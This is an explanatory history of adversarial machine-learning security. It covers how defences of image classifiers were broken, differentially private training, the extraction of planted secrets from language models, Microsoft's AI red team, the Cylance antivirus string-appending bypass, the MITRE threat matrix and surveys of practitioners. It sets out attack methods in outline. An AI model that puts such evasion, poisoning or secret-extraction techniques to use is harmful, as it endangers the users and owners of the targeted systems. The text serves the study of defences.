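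The fast gradient sign method kept failing against distillation even after Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by T, and they said they didn't know why. Papernot and McDaniel's July report was therefore correct about the attack it tested, but resistance to this attack was very weak evidence of resistance to others. An attack may fail just because it searches poorly, so only a successful attack puts an upper limit on a model's robustness.

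### Ten detectors

Since nobody could get networks to classify adversarial examples correctly, some researchers tried to detect and reject them instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers and evaded all ten in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, which they presented at the AISec workshop.

In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner tested ten detectors of adversarial examples against three attackers from Biggio's threat models. One attacker didn't know that a detector existed, one knew everything about it, and one knew what kind of detector it was but had to train a copy. Six of the ten detectors were much less effective than their inventors believed, even against the attacker who didn't know they existed. Against the attacker with full knowledge, five gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple images.

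Two of the detectors illustrate the gap between ignorance and knowledge. Both were networks trained to recognise adversarial examples, and on MNIST both caught about 98 per cent of those made by an attacker who was unaware of them. To attack one of them with full knowledge, Carlini and Wagner joined the classifier and the detector into a single model with one extra category, "adversarial", whose score was

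(D(x) + 1) × (the highest score of any ordinary category),

where the detector raises an alarm if D(x) is above zero. An alarm makes the extra category win, and otherwise an ordinary category wins. An input that makes the combined model choose the attacker's label has therefore fooled both parts at once. The attack succeeded every time, with changes only about 10 per cent larger than an undefended network required.

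Carlini and Wagner warned that the most obvious choice for this formula often makes a defence look much stronger than it is, because gradient descent makes no progress on it. They also warned against testing on MNIST alone. Several defences that made attacks slightly harder on MNIST's handwritten digits made no visible difference on CIFAR-10.

### Why a masked gradient looks like robustness

When an attack program finds no adversarial example, either there is none near the input or the program had no useful gradient to follow. Both produce the same high reported accuracy.

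A defence might round every pixel to the nearest tenth before passing the image to the network. Pixels of 0.52 and 0.53 both become 0.5, so a very small change has no effect on the output. The gradient is therefore zero, and an attack program that follows it never leaves its starting point. But an attacker who may change each pixel by 0.04 can raise 0.52 to 0.56, which rounds to 0.6. The attacker can still cause a wrong answer, even though the gradient no longer helps to find the changes that produce it.

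Researchers call this gradient masking. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, used the term obfuscated gradients for defences whose design makes it unavoidable, and described three kinds with a way round each:

- Shattered gradients don't exist or point the wrong way, as with rounding. If a defence applies a step g that leaves an image nearly unchanged before the classifier f, the attacker runs g as usual to get the network's answer. When she computes the gradient, she pretends that g does nothing. The gradient is slightly wrong, but over many steps it leads to an adversarial example.
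- Stochastic gradients come from defences that alter the image at random, for example by resizing it, so that each attempt gives a different gradient. The attacker averages over many random alterations and follows the average.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when a defence runs an image through a long chain of calculations, such as a loop that pulls it towards typical images. The attacker searches only among images that the loop would leave alone, and so avoids having to compute a gradient through it.

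They also listed signs that a tester can look for:

| Result | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack does better than an attack with many steps | The longer search should find at least as much |
| A black-box attack does better than a white-box one | The white-box attacker can do everything the black-box attacker can |
| An attack with no limit on the change still fails on some images | With no limit, the attacker could replace the whole image |
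| Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed | A working gradient should beat chance |
| A looser limit on the change barely raises the success rate | More room should make the attack much easier |

The one-step adversarial training of 2014 shows the second of these signs.

Athalye and colleagues applied their methods to all nine defences accepted at the 2018 ICLR machine-learning conference that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof, so the result is a fair picture of the field at the time. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly, while staying within the limits each paper had set on the attacker. Accuracy under attack fell to between 0 and 9 per cent for the six and to 55 per cent for the seventh.

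The two others were forms of adversarial training. The stronger one, by Aleksander Mądry and colleagues, chooses the parameters θ to solve

min over θ of the average of [ max over allowed δ of loss(x + δ, y; θ) ].

The inner maximum is the worst change the attacker may make, and the outer minimum trains the network to withstand it. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly, so the designers approximate it by taking many small gradient steps and pulling the image back whenever it leaves the allowed range. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 0.031 per pixel value, this network still classified 47 per cent of images correctly. That was far from secure, since an ordinary network classifies about 95 per cent of unaltered images correctly, but it was consistent with what the designers had claimed, and they had already run all the checks in the table.

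### Thirteen defences that had already faced adaptive attacks

By 2020 adaptive attacks had become the accepted standard for testing defences, and most people who proposed a defence knew they had to attack it themselves. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined thirteen defences from three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. The inventors had all tried to test their defences against adaptive attacks, but Tramèr and colleagues got past every one.

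The group picked its thirteen defences to illustrate a range of strategies, so breaking all of them doesn't establish a failure rate for defences in general, but it does show that sincere attempts at adaptive testing often fell short. No single method of attack would have beaten all thirteen. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" because somebody has to study each defence and fit the attack to it, as Carlini and Wagner had done when they built a special formula for one detector. A defence's inventors are badly placed to do this, because they have to show that no attack works, while a critic needs to find only one that does. The inventors also have less reason to look hard, since a successful attack may leave them without a paper to publish.

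Provable defences offer partial protection. They certify that no change within a given distance can alter a model's answer, but the certificate does not cover larger changes. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), a survey, describes a "Shadow Attack" that makes larger changes that are still hard to see and causes the model to issue a certificate for a wrong answer.

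*A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) credits the guidelines by Tramèr and colleagues with greatly reducing the number of weak defences that attract attention, and counts adversarial training among the few defences that have kept any advantage. Researchers later applied the same standard to defences for language models.

Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein automated part of the work with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), they re-tested more than 50 defended models and found that most of the published figures were too high by over 10 percentage points. AutoAttack can't replace an attack designed for one defence, but it exposes careless testing and lets researchers compare models using the same test. It is the standard test on RobustBench, a public ranking that includes 98 models for CIFAR-10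 and 30 for ImageNet under the usual limits on how much an attack can change each pixel, according to *VanillaBench* (2026).

Image classifiers have become more robust to attack since 2018, but the problem remains unsolved. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), eleven ImageNet models built to resist attack classified 70 to 79 per cent of unaltered photographs correctly. Their accuracy fell to between 39 and 54 per cent when AutoAttack could change each pixel value by up to 4 parts in 255. These eleven were not the strongest models in the comparison.

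### The rules of the game

Nearly all of this work assumed an attacker who starts from a given image and may change it only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues, in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), objected that few real attackers face this limit. Someone trying to get a banned picture past a website's filter can crop it, add a border or write across it, since nobody will compare the result with the original. An attacker who wants a car to overlook a stop sign can cover the sign with a sack. Researchers had chosen Φ, the set of changes the threat model allows the attacker, because it was easy to write down.

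Gilmer and colleagues asked researchers who cite security as their reason for studying a set of rules to describe at least one realistic situation in which a motivated attacker would face those rules. A rough outline would do, but they called an honest attempt at one "the bare minimum". They did not ask researchers to give up hypothetical threats.

The reply to this objection is that researchers should be able to solve this simple problem before harder ones. The small-change rule gives a clear test because everyone agrees that the altered panda is still a panda, and two laboratories can measure the change in the same way. An attacker who can make large changes can usually make small ones too. If researchers can't protect a model against changes that people barely notice, they have little reason to expect success when the attacker can change the image freely.

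This is a good reason to study small changes, but not a strong one for treating a higher score as better security. Athalye and colleagues noted that training against one measure of change gives only limited protection under another. *Auto-ART* cites a later benchmark, MultiRobustBench, which tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. When the benchmark counted the worst result across all the attacks, the models did worse than random guessing. Real attackers also can't always change every pixel, as the small-change rule allows. Someone with a sticker can completely alter one patch of a road sign but can't touch the other pixels, so a model could resist that attack and still fail the standard test.

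## The first security research groups and red teams inside companies, 2016 to 2021

When a company trains a model on its customers' messages, any user, or anyone who copies the model from a phone, may try to extract other people's messages from it. Partly because of problems like this, companies created salaried teams for machine-learning security between 2016 and 2021. Some were research groups, notably at Google, whose members published papers much as they would have at a university. Others grew out of corporate security departments, whose staff were used to breaking into their own company's systems and writing rules for its engineers.

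### Training on private data

In *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016) assumed a strong attacker who knows the training method and can read the finished model's parameters. Six of the seven worked at Google, and the seventh, Ian Goodfellow, had done his part there before leaving for OpenAI. They were thinking of models stored on phones, which answer quickly and don't need to send users' data to a server, but whose parameters an attacker can inspect.

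Differential privacy is a standard that researchers first developed for databases. It compares two sets of training data, d and d′, that differ in a single example. A randomised training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible models,

Pr[M(d) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(d′) ∈ S] + δ.

Adding or removing one training example can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. With ε = 0.5 the factor is about 1.6, so someone studying the model learns little about whether a particular example was in the training data. With ε = 8 the factor is about 3,000, so the guarantee is very weak.

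Ordinary training picks a group of examples, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's parameters, and moves the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the average loss. A single odd example can have a very large gradient and leave its mark on the model. Abadi and colleagues limited this as follows:

1. Clip. Compute the gradient g separately for each example, and replace it with g / max(1, ‖g‖₂ / C), where C is a limit on its length. If C = 4, a gradient of length 10 shrinks to length 4 and one of length 3 stays as it is.
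2. Add noise. Add up the clipped gradients, add random noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate, and divide by the number of examples in the group. With σ = 4 and C = 4 the noise has a standard deviation of 16. One example can contribute at most 4, which the noise hides, but a direction that hundreds of examples share still stands out.
3. Account for the privacy spent. Every step reveals a little about the examples it used. A running account adds up these costs, and training stops when the total reaches a limit fixed in advance.

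Other researchers had already added noise during training, and the biggest advance was in the accounting. Earlier methods worked out an ε and a δ for each step and combined them with a general theorem, which took no account of the particular kind of noise. Abadi and colleagues instead followed the privacy loss, the logarithm of the ratio between an outcome's probabilities under d and d′. Their "moments accountant" records

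α(λ) = log E[exp(λ × privacy loss)]

for a range of values of λ, taking the worst case over all pairs d and d′. These quantities simply add up from step to step, and at the end the accountant converts the total into a guarantee with

δ = min over λ of exp(α(λ) − λε).

For the same training run of 10,000 steps, each using 1 per cent of the data, with σ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the older theorem gave ε = 9.34, while the moments accountant gave 1.26 because its proof was better. The factor e^ε fell from about 11,000 to 3.5.

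The protection reduced accuracy somewhat. The table gives the percentage of test images that the networks classified correctly, with δ = 10⁻⁵ for the private ones.

| Data | No privacy | ε = 8 | ε = 2 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 98.3 | 97 | 95 | 90 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 80 | 73 | 67 | – |

Abadi and colleagues called the loss of accuracy manageable, which is fair for the digits but less so for the photographs. The photograph network lost 13 percentage points at ε = 2, even though it had learned its early layers from a separate collection treated as public, so only its last layers needed protection. The best non-private networks of the time classified about 96.5 per cent of these photographs correctly. The group published its code, and within months *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data* (2016) used the moments accountant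 for a different method of private training.

### Planting secrets

An engineer deciding whether to accept this tradeoff will want to know how much information the model leaks without the protection. *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018) offered a way to measure this. The five researchers worked at Google Brain (one of Google's AI research groups), Berkeley and the National University of Singapore.

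Their test starts with a made-up secret, such as "The random number is 281265017". The engineer plants it in the training data, trains the model as usual, and then compares the planted sentence with the same sentence containing every other nine-digit number. If the model has learned nothing about the secret, it should find the planted number no more probable than the rest. Carlini and colleagues ranked all the candidates by probability and defined

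exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the planted secret).

There are 10⁹ possible nine-digit numbers, so a planted number that ranks first has an exposure of log₂ 10⁹, or about 30 bits. One that ranks in the middle has an exposure of 1 bit, which is typical of a number that was not in the training data. Each additional bit halves the guesses an attacker needs when trying candidates in the model's order. The comparison has to be with similar sentences because a language model assigns higher probability to ordinary phrases than to strange ones, whether or not they were in the training data.

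Checking a billion candidates is barely feasible, so the researchers used an estimate for longer secrets. They scored a sample of candidates, fitted a bell-shaped curve to the scores, and measured how far into the curve's tail the planted secret fell.

They tried this on a small network with about 600,000 parameters, trained on 5 megabytes of financial news. Planting a single copy of a nine-digit number in the training text was enough to make it the most probable of a billion possible numbers. In the example they printed, the planted number was about 15 times as probable as the second-ranked number, which differed from it by one digit.

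A user might never come across the planted number by chance. After "The random number is", the network's most probable next digit was 0, although the planted number began with 2. The researchers searched for it deliberately, treating partly completed numbers as branches of a tree and always extending the most probable branch. This recovered the secret in about 100,000 queries instead of a billion. Extraction always worked when the estimated exposure was above 33 and never when it was below 31.

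They also looked for real secrets in emails that a US regulator had released after investigating the energy company Enron. They trained a separate model on the mail of each employee who had sent a credit-card or social-security number. They extracted three of the ten such numbers they reported on.

In these experiments, the model began memorising secrets before it was overtrained. Exposure rose from the first pass through the data and peaked when the model was performing best on new text. Standard remedies for overtraining made no difference. Filtering secrets out of the data is sensible, but the researchers' automatic filter missed some.

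Differentially private training worked, cutting the exposure of a planted number from 31 bits to less than 4 at every setting Carlini and colleagues tried, though their version took 10 to 100 times as long as ordinary training. One of those settings had an ε of a billion, at which the mathematical guarantee is worthless. They took this to mean that the theory is too pessimistic, and pointed to other studies that had found the same gap between theory and practice. But a low exposure only shows that one way of ordering guesses fails, and they acknowledged that better ones may exist.

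The largest test was on Smart Compose, the Gmail feature that suggests how to finish a sentence. Its model had learned from the emails of millions of people, and it made suggestions to users who had not written those emails. For this test, the researchers planted secrets that were short strings of random words. The attacker knew the first two words and the last two, and had to guess the one or three words in between. The researchers inserted the secrets between one and 10,000 times in a training set of over a billion word sequences.

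The rarest inserted phrases left no measurable trace. Even a phrase inserted 10,000 times had an exposure of only about 10, meaning that about one in a thousand alternative phrases ranked as high or higher. Recovering three missing words from a vocabulary of tens of thousands would take an exposure of about 40 or more. Carlini and colleagues said that engineers could use such results to limit how often a unique phrase may appear and to decide how much noise to add in training.

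Nobody outside Google could have done this experiment, because it required adding text to the company's private training data and training the full model on it. The result is also hard for outsiders to check.

### From Berkeley to Google Brain

Nicholas Carlini made his name by breaking other researchers' defences with his supervisor, David Wagner. He finished his doctorate at Berkeley in 2018 and joined Google Brain. In *Career Update* (Carlini, 2025), he called it "a dream job" and by far the best place to do open research on the problems he thought most important. He didn't mention pay, and the freedoms he praised are usually associated with universities. He wrote this when he was leaving Google because he thought those freedoms had eroded, and the contrast may have made him remember the early years more fondly.

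By 2020, Google Brain had hired both Nicolas Papernot, who had proposed defensive distillation, and the man who broke it. Eight Microsoft employees gave Papernot's affiliation when they thanked him and other researchers for their advice in the acknowledgements of *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020). The eight employees approached the subject from corporate security and had different aims from the researchers they thanked.

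### A red team at Microsoft

Ram Shankar Siva Kumar founded Microsoft's AI red team in 2018. Large companies already had red teams for their networks, but few members of those teams had thought much about learned models. In SC Media's *An inside look at Microsoft's AI Red Team*, Siva Kumar recalled that the industry responded to the altered panda image with "a shrug", because professionals didn't think it was relevant to their own systems. His team's mandate was to make AI systems fail by any means necessary, and so show that academic attacks mattered in practice.

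The field was so small that people joked everyone in it would fit on a 14-foot catamaran, Siva Kumar told CSO in *AI red teaming comes of age* (2026).

He has also called his team the industry's first AI red team, which is doubtful. In 2020 he and his colleagues wrote that Facebook had the first one and that AI red teaming was unexplored elsewhere, though they cited only a paper about a collection of deepfake videos. Microsoft says it formed its team in 2018, while CSO says Siva Kumar launched it in 2019. When Microsoft described its machine-learning security work in October 2020, it said an "Azure Trustworthy Machine Learning team" regularly tested important models and didn't mention an AI red team. The work may have begun before the team was called an AI red team.

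The group could build on the Security Development Lifecycle, a procedure that Microsoft's engineers already followed and that prescribes security checks from design to release. Siva Kumar and colleagues recount that a worm called Code Red spread through the company's web server software in 2001 because of an error in a single line of code. In January 2002 Microsoft stopped writing new software for two months so that security experts and developers could fix known flaws together, and the procedure grew out of that work. Microsoft credits it with a 45 per cent fall in reported vulnerabilities between Windows XP and Windows Vista.

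In November 2019, *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, by Marshall, Parikh, Siva Kumar and a fourth writer, extended the part of this routine that deals with threat models. They intended it as a reference for security design reviews, the meetings where reviewers question a product's designers about what could go wrong. It covered both products built around machine learning and products that only depend on someone else's model. For example, a team whose software calls an outside image classifier would have to consider what happens if someone deliberately makes the classifier give wrong answers.

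Biggio and Roli had asked much the same of researchers, but a company's engineers have to deal with an attack after it happens as well. Siva Kumar and colleagues, who based their paper on interviews at 28 organisations, went through the usual routine and noted where it broke down:

| Task | Ordinary software | Learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Check before release | Tools scan the code for known mistakes | Few tools exist for finding weaknesses without running attacks |
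| Report a flaw | It gets a public reference number and a severity score | Nobody has settled how to score it |
| Contain an attack | Staff disconnect the infected machines | Other systems may depend on the model's answers |
| Find the cause | Investigators examine the machine | They may need the model, its training data or past queries, and it is unclear which |
| Repair | The company issues a patch | Nobody knows how to check that a retrained model works as well as before and lacks the old weakness |

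In 2016, Microsoft's chatbot Tay began posting abuse after members of the public set out to corrupt it. Siva Kumar and colleagues class this as poisoning. Microsoft was able to suspend Tay because it ran the chatbot itself. A manufacturer can't so easily withdraw a model already installed on its customers' devices.

### The Cylance bypass

In July 2019 Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini, who ran a small Sydney security company called Skylight Cyber, showed how awkward such a repair could be. They targeted CylancePROTECT, a BlackBerry antivirus product that used a neural network to decide whether a program was malicious. They picked it because it relied heavily on machine learning and was easy to download.

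The network heavily weighted strings, the pieces of readable text inside a program file. Its makers had also added a mechanism for recognising certain harmless programs, and the researchers found that this mechanism strongly favoured text from one particular game. When they appended a selection of such strings to malicious files, the product classified most of the files as safe. Lowd and Meek had studied the same kind of attack, known as a good-word attack, on spam filters in 2005.

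According to SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, the bypass worked on all of the top ten malicious programs of May 2019 and on nearly 90 per cent of a larger sample of 384. The analysis, the attack and the write-up took about a week.

Skylight called this a universal bypass. BlackBerry (2019) denied this and said the technique got past one component of the product in certain circumstances. In its own tests, Cylance measured a success rate of 50 per cent, much lower than Skylight's figure. But an attacker who fails with one file can try another. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which publishes notices about security flaws, concluded in *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) that the attacker would need little effort at either success rate.

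BlackBerry had a fix within three days. The company added checks for tampering to the software that reads each file, changed the model to keep a few features from dominating its decision, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. It then asked an outside company, SE Labs, to test the new version, and reported the outcome in *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (BlackBerry, 2019).

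The CERT Coordination Center expected the fix to stop the strings that Skylight had used and to make similar attacks harder. It did not expect an easy solution to the underlying weakness, because attackers could almost certainly exploit the remaining features. It based this view on an analogy with image recognition, and admitted that it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of program files restricts attackers more than the structure of images does. Biggio and colleagues' experiments on PDF files suggest that attackers are not much restricted by being able only to add content to a file.

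The centre advised makers of security products to keep signatures and hand-written rules alongside their models. Ashkenazy and Zini likewise favoured a mixture of old and new methods. The centre also advised product makers to test their models with research tools such as CleverHans, a free library of attacks whose contributors included Papernot, Goodfellow and Carlini.

The episode also raised the question of whether researchers should warn a company before publishing an attack on its model. Ashkenazy and Zini didn't warn BlackBerry, because they didn't regard what they had found as a software vulnerability. No line of code was faulty, and the network was behaving as it had been trained to. But criminals could use the method as soon as they read about it, which is the usual argument for coordinated disclosure. BlackBerry responded to the publication by encouraging researchers to contact it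 directly.

### The threat matrix

Security analysts, who watch a company's systems for signs of attack, had little reason to read papers on adversarial examples. But many knew ATT&CK, a catalogue of intruders' methods kept by MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. ATT&CK groups techniques by their purpose in a break-in, such as getting into a network or stealing data. For each technique, it lists attackers known to have used it, suggested ways to detect it and further reading. Siva Kumar and colleagues proposed extending ATT&CK to machine learning and asked researchers to register new attacks in it as they published them.

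In October 2020 Microsoft and MITRE released the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, a table of attacks on machine learning laid out like MITRE's ATT&CK framework. Eleven other organisations took part, including IBM, Nvidia, Bosch, Airbus and the University of Toronto. Microsoft and MITRE chose the familiar layout so that analysts would not have to learn a new system. More than 80 per cent of companies in a survey by Berkeley and the security company McAfee used ATT&CK, according to Dark Reading's *Microsoft & Others Catalog Threats to Machine Learning Systems*.

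Microsoft and MITRE started the matrix with attacks they had checked against systems in commercial use. Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) reported from the company's own experience that thieves usually wanted a copy of a model so they could work out how to evade the original. It also found that attackers combined machine-learning attacks with conventional methods, such as phishing an employee and then moving from that person's computer to others on the network.

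This filled a gap in academic threat models, which mostly assume that an attacker's knowledge stays fixed. A real attacker might start out only able to send queries, then trick an employee into revealing a password, find the model file on a server, and continue with full knowledge of the model. An analyst who sees the stolen password being used can stop the evasion attack before it starts, without knowing anything about gradients.

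The matrix was less useful for judging how often such attacks happened. Microsoft said it had seen a notable increase in attacks on commercial machine-learning systems over four years, but gave no figures. It also quoted a forecast by the consultancy Gartner that, through 2022, 30 per cent of cyberattacks on AI would use poisoning, model theft or adversarial examples. This was an estimate of the share of attacks that would use those methods, not of the total number of attacks. The people who broke Cylance's detector were researchers looking for a weakness to publish.

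More organisations joined in 2021, and MITRE and Microsoft released a second version called ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems), according to a University of South Australia glossary. The Cylance bypass became one of ATLAS's case studies.

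## What surveys of practitioners found, 2020 to 2026

ATLAS lists ways to attack a learned model but doesn't show how often attackers use them. In *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice* (2021), Hyrum Anderson of Microsoft counted more than 2,300 papers on adversarial machine learning in six years. He contrasted them with a recent survey in which almost 90 per cent of companies and government bodies said they weren't equipped to protect their models. He probably meant the interviews that Siva Kumar and other Microsoft colleagues had published the year before.

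### What practitioners worried about

Siva Kumar and colleagues spoke to the developer who built the models and the person responsible for security, sometimes the same person, at each of 28 organisations. Every organisation said the security of its AI systems mattered to its business. Only five had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and only six were ready to assign staff to the problem. Of the 25 that gave a clear answer, 22 lacked the right tools. The paper's introduction gives this figure as 25 out of 28, apparently by including three government bodies that gave no clear answer.

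Many security analysts assumed that free machine-learning libraries from companies such as Google and Facebook had already been tested against attack. Some organisations that rented models from a supplier expected the supplier to secure the models.

Ten organisations said poisoning was the attack that would hurt them most, six said model theft, and only two said adversarial examples, the subject of most of the academic work. Siva Kumar and colleagues suspected that poisoning came first because respondents remembered Tay. If so, the ranking partly reflects news coverage. The sample also left out start-ups and leaned towards sectors that take security seriously, so organisations in general may have been even less prepared.

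Boenisch and colleagues (2021) scored practitioners on their awareness of security and privacy. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) reports that the 83 participants scored low overall, though people who developed models did better than people who only applied them. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of participants at 72 and attributes the low awareness to a habit of putting functionality first. The score combined ordinary cybersecurity, privacy and attacks on models, so a low total doesn't show which of the three a participant was least aware of.

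Mink and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 people about obstacles to defending machine-learning systems against attacks. Their title includes the quotation "Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy". According to Kakkad and colleagues' summary, a key obstacle was that practitioners had little exposure to these attacks or to tools for dealing with them. Interviews with so few people can identify an obstacle but can't show how common it is.

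For *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (2021), Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues asked 15 people at European start-ups to draw the system they worked on and mark where someone might attack it. Many confused attacks on the model with ordinary security breaches. One took "backdoor" to mean a malicious software package. Another thought an attacker would have to get through Google's cloud security to poison the data, although the attacker could have uploaded bad data as a user.

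Seven of the 15 participants doubted that a real attacker would have the motive or the skill. Eight described measures that make attacks on a model harder, such as retraining it or having a person check the data, but they had often adopted these for other reasons. One participant, who worked in cybersecurity, had seen many criminals exploit gaps in AI systems who probably did not know that the technique had an academic name.

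In their drawings, 11 of the 15 practitioners presented their project as a sequence of steps, and six described several uses of machine learning within it, whereas researchers usually attack one model on its own.

The paper's sample of fifteen people from small firms can't represent an industry, and two multinationals refused to take part after assessing the risk. The paper dates the interviews to 2019 but attributes their move online to the COVID-19 pandemic, so the date is uncertain.

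### Reports of real attacks

In an online questionnaire, Grosse and colleagues asked a larger group of 139 practitioners directly whether anyone had bypassed their AI systems, and 24 said yes. Of those, six reported data breaches, four reported ordinary security problems such as hijacked computing power, and nine gave too little detail to classify.

The remaining reports described three cases of evasion and two of poisoning. Two of the evasion cases were image-recognition errors in self-driving vehicles, and the people who reported them doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. In the third, users of a recruitment system sent spam to improve their job search. One poisoning report was vague. In the other, a partner company's employees who labelled training data felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work.

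At most three of the 139 respondents described what looks like a deliberate attack on a model, and nothing in their descriptions suggests that the attacker used an algorithm. The survey shows that such attacks happen, but not how often. The figure may be too high because some people declined to take part, saying they knew little about the subject or thought it irrelevant to them. It may be too low because up to 35 respondents were academics without industry experience, and because respondents couldn't report attacks they hadn't noticed.

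The researchers checked for careless answers by including an invented attack among the real ones. In the invented attack, a pattern in the training data deletes the model after training. Some respondents were very worried about it, but respondents as a whole were much less worried about it than about the real attacks. People who said they knew about attacks on machine learning worried more about them and had more protections in place. The survey can't show whether knowledge led to worry or the other way round.

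Respondents who dismissed poisoning or evasion most often said that outsiders couldn't get at the necessary data.

### What an outsider can reach

A survey can check a claim about access to a system more easily than it can count attacks. For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues recruited 271 practitioners between April and July 2023, mainly through LinkedIn, online communities and personal contacts. They used the literature to identify what access each of the six most studied attacks requires, then asked respondents whether a third party could reach those parts of their own systems.

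The six attacks were poisoning, backdoors, evasion, model extraction, membership inference and property inference. In membership inference, an attacker tries to tell from a model's answers whether a particular record was in its training data. In property inference, the attacker uses the model's weights to deduce something about the training data as a whole, such as the proportion of women in it.

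| Attack | What an outsider must reach | Share of respondents who allow it |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Training data | 6.6% |
| Backdoor | Training data and inputs | 4.7% |
| White-box evasion | Model and inputs | 4.1% |
| Black-box evasion | Inputs | 34.6% |
| Model extraction, membership inference | Inputs and answers | 35 to 37% |
| Property inference | Model | 4.8% |

About a quarter of respondents skipped at least one question about access, so the true shares are probably somewhat higher. Every attack was possible against at least one respondent. Researchers had tested most defences for image classifiers against white-box attackers, but such attackers had the necessary access in only about one case in 25. Most companies either let outsiders send inputs and see the answers or gave them no access.

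The researchers then compared the number of queries that published attacks need with the number that respondents allow. The percentages leave out the 19.1 per cent who didn't answer.

| Queries allowed or needed | Respondents | Black-box evasion papers | Model extraction papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 | 5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 | 9 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 | 16 |
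| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 | 10 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – | – |

Grosse and colleagues conclude that research concentrates on a middle range of query limits that companies seldom choose. This overstates the mismatch because, as they acknowledge, an attack that needs 500 queries also works on a model that accepts any number. Adding up the rows shows that an attacker who needs 1,000 queries could send them to about 24 per cent of the models, while one who needs only a handful could try about 44 per cent. The difference is a good reason to develop attacks that use fewer queries, but existing attacks already have plenty of possible targets.

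The assumptions about poisoning look less realistic. Most of the poisoning papers, and 20 of the 32 backdoor papers, assume the attacker can alter between 10 and 30 per cent of the training data. Outsiders can rarely edit a company's data directly, but they can publish material that the company later collects. In the survey, 30.3 per cent of respondents used no public data, and another 20.4 per cent drew less than a tenth of their data from public sources. Even a company that takes 30 per cent of its data from the web is unlikely to take it all from one attacker, so the papers are probably further from practice than these figures suggest.

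Nearly half the respondents, 48.1 per cent, took a model that someone else had trained and adapted it to their own data. An attacker can also compromise such a model by planting a backdoor in the original, which doesn't require access to the company's data. Twelve of the 32 backdoor papers studied this situation, so research matched practice fairly well here.

More than half the respondents worked with inputs of between 10 and 1,000 features, while a single ImageNet photograph usually has over 100,000 numbers. The tiny changes that fooled image classifiers worked by adding up across many values, so an attack is much harder to hide in a table of 50 columns. Respondents who knew about AI security gave outsiders about as much access as everyone else did, which suggests that business needs determine how much access outsiders get.

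Grosse and colleagues put their margin of error at around 6 per cent, but that calculation assumes a random sample, which they didn't have. Most participants worked in Europe or North America, and they could report only the access they knew about. The researchers based their comparison with research on existing reviews, some of which covered only image recognition. An attacker with access could also attempt an attack but wouldn't necessarily succeed.

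### "Real attackers guess"

In July 2022, Kathrin Grosse presented survey results at a research seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany. Several participants from industry responded that "real attackers guess", which prompted the position paper *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022). The paper argued that attackers beat learned systems with simple tricks, so security staff have sensibly given academic defences a low priority. According to their conference poster, four of the six writers worked in industry, at Meta, Norton and Robust Intelligence.

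"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients" first examined the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, and found no case that involved adversarial examples or gradients. The researchers then obtained data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing sites, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 pages. Most of these were unlike anything in its training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found decades-old evasion techniques.

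The argument also covers what an attacker has to beat, such as Facebook's layered spam detection, in which each layer mixes learned models with other methods. The first layers stop large-scale attacks, including attempts to learn about the system by sending it many queries. Few events reach the bottom layer, where deep learning is most useful. The verdict is delayed, so a spammer can't easily tell which part of the system caught him.

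Apruzzese and colleagues also objected to measuring the resources an attack requires by counting queries. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, the winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing. A criminal who pays for labour might well prefer the third-place team's method. Of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort.

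They therefore argued that threat models should cover the whole system and its costs, and that a defence may be worth having even if it only stops attackers with limited knowledge. This conflicts with the rule that a defence must withstand adaptive attacks.

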